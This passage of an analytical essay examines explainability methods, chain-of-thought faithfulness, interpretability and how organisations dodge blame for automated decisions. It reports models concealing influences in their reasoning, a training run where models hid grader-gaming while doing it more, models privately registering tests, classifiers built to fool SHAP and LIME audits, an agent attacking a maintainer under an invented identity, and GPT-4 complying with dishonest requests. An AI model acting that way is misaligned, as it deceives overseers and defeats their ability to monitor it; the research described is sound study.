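Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant an 80 per cent chance of repaying but gives a man with a low income and a missed payment only 40 per cent. The model's average output is 70 per cent when only his income is taken into account and 60 per cent when only the missed payment is. If income is counted first, it accounts for 10 points of the drop and the missed payment for the other 30. If the missed payment is counted first, each accounts for 20. Averaged over the two orders, income accounts for 15 points and the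 missed payment for 25, which add up to the drop of 40.

The model cannot run without a value for income, so SHAP substitutes values from a comparison group and averages the results. The choice of group can change the answer completely. If the lender compared the man only with other people who had missed a payment, the starting point would be 60 per cent, and SHAP would attribute all 20 points of the drop to income and none to the missed payment. Both sets of figures are correct SHAP values for the same refusal, so a lender that wanted to avoid discussing payment records could choose the second set.

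LIME and SHAP can also contradict each other. For example, a lender might refuse everyone who earns less than £30,000, including an applicant who earns £20,000. If LIME tests only incomes within a few thousand pounds of his, the decision never changes, so LIME gives income a coefficient of zero. SHAP compares him with typical applicants and attributes the entire refusal to his income. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), found that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way to resolve these disagreements and relied on rules of thumb.

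In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved that changing the settings does not remove the problem. They studied methods, including SHAP, whose shares always add up to the gap between a person's output and a baseline. For moderately complex types of model, using these shares to predict how the output will respond to a change in a feature may work no better than random guessing. In the income cut-off example, SHAP gives the man's income a large negative share, yet a rise from £20,000 to £25,000 would not help him at all, though it might help a great deal under a different model with the same share. The results concern what the methods can guarantee, and the shares remain a good guide for a nearly linear model. But someone has to test the model to know that it is nearly linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that running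 the model on altered inputs can work better than the attribution methods when the question is specific enough.

A company can exploit LIME and SHAP to hide what its model bases decisions on. Both methods feed the model altered copies of real records, many with combinations of values that no real person has. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that detected such copies. The classifiers used a sensitive attribute such as race for real people and a harmless feature for the artificial records, so the explanations pointed to the harmless feature. The trick worked more reliably against LIME than against SHAP.

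In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji, Hiromi Arai and colleagues searched for short lists of rules that closely imitated an unfair model but looked fairer, without tampering with the model itself. A company could publish such a list as its explanation, and the list would agree with most of the company's decisions. An applicant who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it was chosen because it looked fair, because she would need to see the others that the company could have given.

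### The smallest change that would have passed her

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people what would have had to be different. A counterfactual explanation might read, "With an income of £32,000, you would have got the loan." It leaves the company's code secret, and a person with no training in statistics can understand it. To find one, a computer looks for an altered record *x′* that minimises

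$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where *f* is the model, *y′* is the output the person wanted and *x* is her real record. The first term penalises records that miss the desired output, and the second penalises records that differ a lot from hers. The computer raises the weight *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell measured the distance *d* by adding up the changes to each feature, after dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people.

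Many different records can satisfy this search. Suppose the screening tool did use the readable rule, which adds three points per year of payroll work and subtracts half a point per month out of work. The applicant needs six more points to reach the pass mark of 60. Two more years of payroll work would be enough. So would a gap of six months instead of eighteen, or one more year of payroll work combined with a gap of twelve months.

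Which of these changes is smallest depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the computer divides each change by how much that factor typically varies among applicants. If gaps typically vary by four months and payroll experience by two years, shortening the gap by twelve months is a distance of 3 and adding two years of experience is a distance of 1, so the computer reports the experience. If gaps typically vary by twelve months and experience by one year, the distances are 1 and 2, and it reports the gap. The employer could truthfully tell the applicant that two more years of payroll work would have got her an interview, without mentioning that a shorter gap would have done the same.

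Counterfactuals are also inefficient at revealing errors in the data or the computation, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out. If the tool had misread a date and given the applicant a gap of thirty months, a counterfactual about her experience would not reveal the error. The article proposes letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The applicant could then ask about the gap directly, and the employer could not choose the question for her.

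### Can an explanation show that the decision was wrong?

Even an honest explanation may not be enough to overturn a refusal. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should make decision-makers reverse a decision by their own standards. They take the example of a bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay. A refusal is "normatively" incorrect if the person would have repaid. The bank cannot know this in advance, so it lends to anyone whose probability of repaying, given the relevant facts, is above some threshold. A refusal is "epistemically" incorrect if the true probability is above the threshold but the bank's model or data puts it below.

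A counterfactual explanation describes two nearly identical people who get opposite decisions. If they deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the explanation does not show whether it wrongly refused one or wrongly accepted the other. Similar people also do not always deserve the same decision. A lender can properly accept an applicant of 18 and refuse an otherwise identical one of 17, because the younger one lacks the legal capacity to borrow.

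Freiesleben and colleagues prove an even weaker result for LIME. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised a person's chance of approval, which seems backwards. If it is backwards, the model's probability estimate is wrong for some similar person, but the error may be too small to change anyone's decision. Most models have errors of this kind, so we learn little about this person's case from finding one.

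They think more ordinary evidence should lead to a reversal. The person might prove that the bank had a fact wrong and that the same model would have accepted her given the right one. She might produce a relevant fact that the model never considered. Or she might show that equally well-supported models disagree about her. If 30 per cent of them would accept her and 70 per cent would refuse, one picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. To make such challenges possible, they propose telling people what information the decision-maker used and letting them try alternative inputs.

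Their argument is convincing for someone who says "I would have repaid." The payroll applicant complains instead that her illness should not have counted, and this could be a good complaint even if 54 was an accurate estimate of how well she would do the job. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to the decision-maker's standards. For such a challenge, a counterfactual can be much more useful than it is for proving an error. If the tool consistently scores her CV 61 without the gap and 54 with it, the gap made the difference.

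### What the model writes about its own answer

All this may still be necessary when a language model writes its reasons in plain English, because those reasons may not be what produced the output. The screening tool already returns a one-line comment with each score, but if it writes the comment after the score, the comment cannot have affected the score.

Many newer models write out long reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, but it may leave out other things that affected it, and sometimes it may have little influence itself. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal activity in which the models settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

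Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it names the factors that drove the answer. They can test this by adding a factor themselves and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

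In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so readers could not treat detail as a sign of honesty.

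Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, the hints influenced the answer 10,276 times. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency. These figures are somewhat uncertain because deciding whether a text "acknowledges" a hint takes judgement, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

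Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An applicant normally sees at most the final answer, so if the vendor keeps the reasoning, it may hold a much more informative account than the applicant receives.

Quiz questions with planted hints are very different from hiring decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on realistic decisions, including whether to interview candidates for a software job. One language model proposed factors that might matter. For each one, another program made two versions of each application that differed, as far as possible, only in that factor. The researchers flagged a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in its written reasoning in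 no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

Five of the seven models favoured female candidates without mentioning it, and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans, across 1,336 pairings of a CV with the job description. The effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. In a parallel test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and a minor weakness in the other. Each explanation would have seemed sensible to anyone who read it alone.

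Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of these effects may partly reflect other differences between the versions. The method also finds only factors that a person or program has proposed for testing, and it proves a tendency in the model, not the cause of any one decision. The model responded to each version only once, so some decisions will have changed through ordinary run-to-run variation. The evidence of bias is that, over hundreds of pairs, more decisions change in one direction than in the other.

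Some evidence suggests that models trained to reason describe what influenced their answers more accurately. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned planted cues significantly more often than other models did. But Arcuschin and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared a reasoning model with a related, conventionally trained model on loan decisions. Both had the same number of unmentioned biases, though the biases differed. Perhaps reasoning models are better at mentioning an obvious hint than a slight preference present across thousands of decisions.

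Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning something that it still does. Google analysed a small earlier training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with taking shortcuts, such as gaming an automatic grader, became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the work itself became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

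This was one small run, and the model never went into a product. But a well-meaning vendor could easily cause the same problem. If it trained its screening tool not to comment on illness or career breaks, the tool might stop mentioning them but still mark people down for them.

Written reasoning is also likely to become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training makes models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that later stages of training can make them better at controlling what the reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures, but concludes from them that its models will become harder to monitor through what they write.

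### Looking inside the model

If a model's words are unreliable, researchers can try to read its internal activity instead. For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break a model down into understandable parts and describe how they together produce its behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that by December 2026 the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) describes as a turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". A full account of how a model works is no longer the main goal of two of the best-placed teams in the world,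 so an employer can hardly be expected to supply one for a single CV.

Researchers have made more progress on partial accounts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must have carried. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the conversation as a test, although its text never mentioned this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

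The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The descriptions can also pick up a user's gender or occupation from context, but a model may represent such information without using it. If they showed that the screening model had linked the applicant's gap with illness, someone would still have to establish that this link lowered her score.

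A more immediate obstacle is that reading a model's activations requires either a copy of the model or the cooperation of the firm that runs it. In the applicant's case, that firm is neither her employer nor the vendor.

### Is an explanation the right thing to ask for?

Babic and colleagues think the search for explanations is largely a mistake. They argue that people can reasonably trust a system nobody understands if it is reliable and its use is justified. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, because trials and regulators give them grounds to rely on it. Conversely, they imagine a transparent formula for allocating donor organs that nobody should trust, because it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

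Their argument rests on a distinction between motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which show that the act was right. An explanation should give motivating reasons, which methods such as LIME cannot do, while a justification needs only normative ones. They compare justification to review by an American appeal court, which checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors, without investigating what privately moved the judge. For an AI system, they take a justification to be an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

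This shifts the question from the machine to the people who use it, where it usually belongs. Müller similarly writes that people want explainable AI to let the humans who use a system explain their own decisions. An employer could do this without knowing anything about activations, by showing that the tool's scores predict who becomes a good payroll clerk and that relying on them is fair to rejected applicants.

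But the sports-car example also counts against giving up on explanation. The formula is unacceptable because it includes an irrelevant factor, and people can object to that factor only because they can see it. If a neural network applied the same rule, the overall pattern of organ allocation might look reasonable, and people would accept the justification unless someone had tested whether the patient's car made a difference. The paracetamol comparison has a similar limit. People trust a drug because of its trials, and an employer that has never checked whether its tool picks good clerks has no comparable evidence. Even a successful trial would not settle whether the tool treated one applicant properly. Someone can justify a decision without a full account of the mechanism, but they still need to know which facts affected it.

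### What the applicant could learn

Suppose the employer and its suppliers cooperated and tried every method on the payroll applicant's CV. SHAP might indicate that the eighteen-month gap lowered her score by seven points compared with the average applicant. Disclosing this would be a serious admission. But a result of zero would reassure her only if she knew whom the vendor had compared her with. If everyone in the comparison group had a similar gap, the result would be zero however the tool scored gaps.

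A counterfactual could tell her how to pass next time, such as by gaining two more years of payroll experience. To find out whether the gap affected the result, she would have to insist on one that changed only the gap.

If the tool's own comment mentioned the gap, the employer would have trouble arguing that the gap was irrelevant, although models sometimes mention a fact only to dismiss it. If the comment did not mention the gap, she would have learned little, because models often fail to mention what influenced them. The longer reasoning behind the comment would be more useful, if the vendor had kept it.

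The firm that runs the language model might find signs in its activations that it had associated the gap with illness, which her CV does not mention. None of the other methods could easily show that. The employer's figures on how well the scores predict performance would show whether the tool was worth using, but not why it gave her 54.

The most direct way to answer her letter would be to score her CV repeatedly with and without the gap, using the same version of the model and keeping everything else unchanged. This would show whether she lost the interview because of the gap, though it would not explain how the model works.

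## How do organisations use the uncertainty to avoid blame?

An employer could ask the vendor to score the applicant's CV with and without the gap, but one that feared the result could skip the test and rely on the uncertainty. It could blame a bug or a recruiter, present its managers' choice as the software's, or spread the decision over so many firms that none seems to have made it. It could also send her complaint through a process that nobody she can reach can change. Organisations did all of this long before language models, but opaque and non-deterministic systems make such excuses easier to believe.

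### Many firms and a bug

Nguyen and colleagues start from four barriers to accountability for computer systems that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. One is the problem of many hands. The other three are that people dismiss failures as bugs, blame convenient targets, and claim the benefits of owning software while disclaiming liability for the harm it causes.

The people who contribute to an AI system now often work for different companies, as in the applicant's case. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed an engineer who imagined a developer saying "I am just using someone else's component", and who compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier. Each firm may describe its own part accurately. But a firm that did only part of the work may still have to answer for it, because buying a component and putting it to use is the firm's own decision. The division of work does make the applicant's task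 harder, since she may need records from three companies to learn what one of them decided.

A firm that calls the score a bug admits that something went wrong and denies only that anyone intended it. In ordinary software, this admission can expose someone to blame. Another interviewee pointed out that an engineer can trace a fault to, say, line 300 of a particular file, and so to the person who wrote it. A language model has no such line, so its owner can call a bad output a fluke without finding the cause or promising to fix it.

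The excuse that an outcome was unpredictable is weaker for a thousand decisions than for one. An employer cannot foresee which applicants will lose out through random variation, but if it has measured how often the tool gives different results for the same application, it knows roughly how many will, and it has accepted that number. If it has never measured this, it chose to reject people with a tool without knowing how consistent the tool was.

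### Blaming the nearest employee

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the system is protected at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the operators the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's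 managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a pipe, and the repair of that pipe set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that public accounts concentrated on them and neglected the people who had designed the control room and managed the plant.

The same thing can happen when the employee was at fault. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, although the automated system had also failed to identify the victim, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out. *What's my role?* (2024), which maps the responsibilities behind the crash, considers the driver blameworthy for not watching the road properly. It also notes that Uber had not monitored whether the driver stayed alert,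 because the company underestimated how much people stop paying attention to automation they trust. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received probation.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests two reasons why blame falls on the nearest operator. The operator is often the easiest person to sue, and observers notice the operator's failure to step in before other causes.

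Nobody at the applicant's employer approves individual rejections. Suppose the employer responds to criticism by having a recruiter confirm each one. If she sees only the score and has 300 rejections to confirm in a morning, she will catch few errors but will have signed off on every rejection. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that providers benefit from putting a "human in the loop" because it shifts liability to users and contractors, while the provider disclaims responsibility for any later harm.

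To judge whether the recruiter had real control, we need to know what she could see, how long she had to decide and what happened when she disagreed with the tool. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with technology for emergencies, recommends logging both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. With such a log, the recruiter could show that she had no way to check the score.

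### Presenting a choice as the machine's

Managers can also blame a machine for decisions they made themselves. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), by analogy with laundering illegal cash by mixing it into a legitimate business's takings.

The simplest example from Rubel and colleagues involves no machine. The chair of a university department can abolish a subject but wants to avoid angering its teachers. She hands the question to a committee that she has filled with the subject's opponents, and when the teachers complain, she tells them that the committee decided. In a second version, the chair sets up a committee because she believes in departmental democracy, although she knows that any committee would vote the same way. Rubel and colleagues do not consider this laundering, because the chair has to answer only for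 delegating the decision and can honestly explain why she did so.

Under this definition, someone launders their agency if they meet five conditions. They are morally responsible for a matter, and they give a person, process or system a causal part in it. They imply that this person, process or system has qualities such as neutrality or reliability. By doing so, they obscure how far they caused the outcome themselves, and as a result they fail to give a proper account of what happened.

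Two features of Uber's app show how the definition separates similar cases. The app reminds drivers when they are close to their earnings goal, which keeps them working. Some people find this manipulative, but Uber has openly explained the purpose of the reminders, so Rubel and colleagues do not count it as laundering. The app also tells drivers when higher "surge" prices are likely in an area. Drivers then go there, which makes the surge less likely. Uber's chief executive said of these prices, "The market is setting the price", but Uber had designed the pricing system and sent the message that drew the drivers in.

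Public bodies can do the same. From 2012, Houston's school district used a company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and dismissed many of those with low ratings. The teachers could not check their scores. The district also refused to correct individual errors, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's rating. It defended the formula as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues argue that pupils' progress is a poor measure of how well a teacher teaches, so the district gave the dismissed teachers a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs. In 2017, a court allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that the district had violated their right to fair procedure, and the district then settled. Rubel and colleagues mistakenly write that the court agreed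 with this claim.

An organisation can use a scoring system without laundering its agency. A Wisconsin judge cited a high risk score from COMPAS when he sentenced Eric Loomis, but also gave reasons of his own. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because of those independent reasons, and told judges not to use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues approve because this leaves the responsibility with the judge. They concede that the judge might have found his reasons only after seeing the score. Requiring judges to state independent reasons cannot guarantee that those reasons led to the decision.

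By this test, the applicant's employer would be laundering its agency if it told her that "an objective assessment" had found her unsuitable, when its managers had picked the pass mark and never checked whether the scores predicted good work. It could use the same tool without laundering its agency if it said that it had chosen to reject everyone who scored below 60 and defended that choice. Rubel and colleagues say that a company can launder its agency through negligence alone, so the label does not prove that the employer intended to deceive.

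### Complaints that reach nobody

In his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies describes a less overt way to evade blame, the "accountability sink". The publisher's description, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), defines this as a system that delegates decisions to a complex rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake.

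250bpm's *Accountability sinks* retells one of the book's examples. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport without import papers. They could not be sent on to the customer in Athens, and nobody could correct the error and send them back, so staff put all 440 into an industrial shredder. Each person followed a procedure whose writers had presumably never imagined this case.

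Davies proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This explains why shouting at an airline's gate staff is unfair and useless. Sinks and crumple zones both involve an employee who cannot change the outcome, but in a crumple zone the organisation lets people blame her, while in a sink she truthfully says she cannot change it and the complaint stops there. A review in The Irish Times (2025) reads the book as an indictment of how organisations design and manage such systems, though it observes that the idea may at first look like an excuse for people involved in wrongdoing.

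Davies's law describes individuals better than institutions. The employer's helpdesk staff may be unable to reverse the applicant's rejection, but somebody can change the pass mark, and somebody decided not to give the helpdesk the power to reverse rejections. The applicant needs to find those people, and an accountability sink makes that difficult even if nobody built it for that purpose.

### Can accountability be impossible?

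Nguyen and colleagues go further than Davies and claim that some arrangements make accountability impossible. In their 15 papers, they marked 315 passages about conditions that rule out accountability, and they then marked another 248 in the 27 interviews. Thirteen of the interviewees were technical specialists, seven were lawyers, and seven studied AI's social side. One researcher coded all the interviews, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They turned each of the 20 resulting conditions into a question, such as whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. They then answered the questions for OpenClaw using its documentation, the software maintainer's account of the agent's attack on him, and a security analysis. The three conditions they did not detect were people deferring to the AI's judgement, people arguing that it was too complex to govern,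 and commercial pressure.

This method can establish that experts recognise these conditions, but not how common they are. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the count of 17 may be high partly because OpenClaw is unusually autonomous. They derive the claim that accountability is impossible from their definitions, and the method cannot establish it. The claim is also much weaker than the word "impossible" suggests, because they accept that new rules, different liability law or changed incentives could resolve most of their conditions.

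On their account, the software itself still cannot be held accountable, because it cannot feel punishment or remorse. But this matters only if nobody else can answer for the software, and usually its owner can. The OpenClaw agent used an invented human identity, nobody had registered it, and its operator could not be identified for more than a week. Requiring operators to register their agents could remove much of this obstacle.

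Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes between understanding a government agency's reasons for a decision and identifying the official or institution responsible for it. Outsiders may be able to do only the second. The applicant is in this position, because she knows who rejected her but not why.

A company could also excuse itself by claiming that it could not have predicted or controlled what its system did. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody controls what they do closely enough to be responsible for it. One of his examples is a robot toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such gaps exist, but they imagine a manufacturer that sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If the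 manufacturer then argued that the learning process was opaque and the injury unforeseeable, it would be laundering its agency by drawing attention away from its decision to sell the toy. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn that organisations exploit the idea that AI is beyond human control, which one interviewee called "accountability washing".

### Do vague instructions make people less honest?

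These accounts assume that people behave worse when they can deny what they asked for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard task in which participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned 1 to 6 US cents for each, depending on the number they reported. They could therefore lie for money without being caught in any particular lie.

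The 597 people in the first study either reported the rolls themselves or used a machine. Some wrote explicit rules telling the machine what to report for each number. Others chose whether to train it on honest, partly dishonest or entirely dishonest examples. The rest turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75 per cent with explicit rules, 50 per cent with training examples and 15 per cent with the dial.

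Köbis and colleagues predicted that people would be less honest when using the training examples or the dial, because these offer more plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. The researchers had not expected the fall from 95 to 75 per cent, and deniability hardly explains it, since a person who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has put the lie in writing. Perhaps any intermediary makes dishonesty easier, and a vague interface makes it easier still.

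In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the interface was vaguer, but about half did so whichever interface they had. The delegators were about as dishonest as in the first study. There was no sign that people sought deniability, although they took advantage of it when they had it.

Instructions in ordinary language, like those people give to language models, had a milder effect. Of the instructions that 390 participants wrote for the task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, by the participants' own classification. Participants did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people. This fits the idea that deniability matters, because people who write out an instruction have to say more or less what they want. The vendor's written instructions to the screening model might therefore show what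 the vendor wanted. But an instruction to "find candidates who will stay" would work more like the dial, since it sets a goal and leaves the method to the model.

Machine assistants also complied with dishonest requests more often than human ones. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people carried out fully dishonest requests in the die task 42 per cent of the time, even though they earned a bonus for complying, while OpenAI's GPT-4 did so 93 per cent of the time. In a similar game about evading tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The models tested are now old, and explicitly forbidding them to misreport the rolls cut their compliance sharply, so the percentages may be a poor guide to current systems. Still, a firm that replaces a clerk with a machine loses someone who might have refused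 an order and could later have testified about it.

The experiments show that vague delegation encourages dishonest requests. However, the stakes in the die task were a few cents and nobody asked the participants to defend themselves afterwards, so the results leave open whether managers later blame the machine and whether anyone believes managers who do.

### Do observers let the firm off?

Experiments on whether people accept the excuse have produced mixed results. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), ran eight studies about a company whose hiring process discriminated against women. People were less outraged, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable, when an algorithm discriminated than when a human recruiter did. They thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice.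 However, companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality, and using an algorithm protected them less from blame when people learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had written it.

However, later research co-written by Bigman found the opposite about motives. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies in which 1,252 people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. The paper is a short conference abstract and does not explain the difference. If people's assumptions about algorithms vary this much with the setting or change over time, a company cannot rely on them for protection.

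The kind of harm may matter too. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes work on service-industry mistakes in which people blamed a robot less than a human worker but held the company more responsible. Perhaps people see that a robot cannot control what it does and look for someone who can. With discrimination, they may look for a prejudiced person instead, and when they do not find one, they become less angry with everyone.

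People who receive an unfavourable decision may also be more forgiving than outsiders would expect. *For Me or Against Me?* found that they thought the decision fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. An applicant who assumes that software is impartial is less likely to complain to the employer.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with real money. Each of 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. The delegate was another participant in one group and an equally accurate algorithm in the other. The person affected could then add to or take away from the chooser's earnings. After a failure, choosers who had relied on their own work received an average of €0.85 from the person affected, while those who had delegated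 to the algorithm received €1.30, a statistically significant difference. Those who had delegated to a human received about 10 cents more than those who had relied on their own work, which was not a significant difference.

Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people to escape punishment, but their figures support this only weakly. The right comparison is between the gain from delegating to a machine, about 44 cents, and the gain from delegating to a human, about 10 cents. Judging from the published averages and significance tests, a gap this large could easily arise by chance with so few participants. The choosers did not exploit any leniency either, since those offered an algorithm were not significantly more likely to delegate than those offered a human.

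There is some evidence that people hand over unpleasant decisions in settings closer to real management. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany about personnel decisions. Participants tended to delegate dismissals, rather than promotions, to an algorithm. This is consistent with avoiding blame, but they may simply have found dismissals unpleasant.

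### When the excuse reaches a court

The best-known case of an organisation's attempt to blame its chatbot ended in failure. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

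Moffatt had kept a screenshot, so nobody had to reproduce the chatbot's answer or explain why it gave it. The tribunal only had to decide who was responsible for the answer. It found that the airline had been careless, not that it had intended to deceive anyone, and its rulings do not bind other courts. Even so, this is a clear case of an organisation denying responsibility for its own system and a tribunal rejecting the denial.

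It is alleged, but not proven, that the American health insurer UnitedHealth used its nH Predict tool to evade responsibility. The tool predicts how long patients need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company, claiming that it had used the tool to override doctors and cut off payment. They also claimed that it kept using the tool despite knowing that patients who appealed usually won. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue the claim that the company had broken its contract, which promised that clinical staff would make these decisions. The ruling did not decide what part the tool had played in any refusal. To decide that, a court would need evidence of how often staff departed from the tool's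 predictions and what happened to staff who did.

Much less is clear about the American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. *Newsweek* reported in November that American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not yet released its findings. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to *The Next Web*.

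These statements can all be true, because software can work as designed on old data and still contribute to a disaster. They do not prove that anyone is evading blame. Amodei's ignorance may well be honest, since a supplier often cannot see how a military customer uses its model. But in Müller's terms, the opacity may be shallow, because the Pentagon could know much of what the public does not. If it has the records and withholds them, the suppliers' honest ignorance will help it avoid answering. The statement that a human makes the final decision has the same weakness as the recruiter's signature, because it does not show what that person could see or how long they had. They may have had little time, since Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

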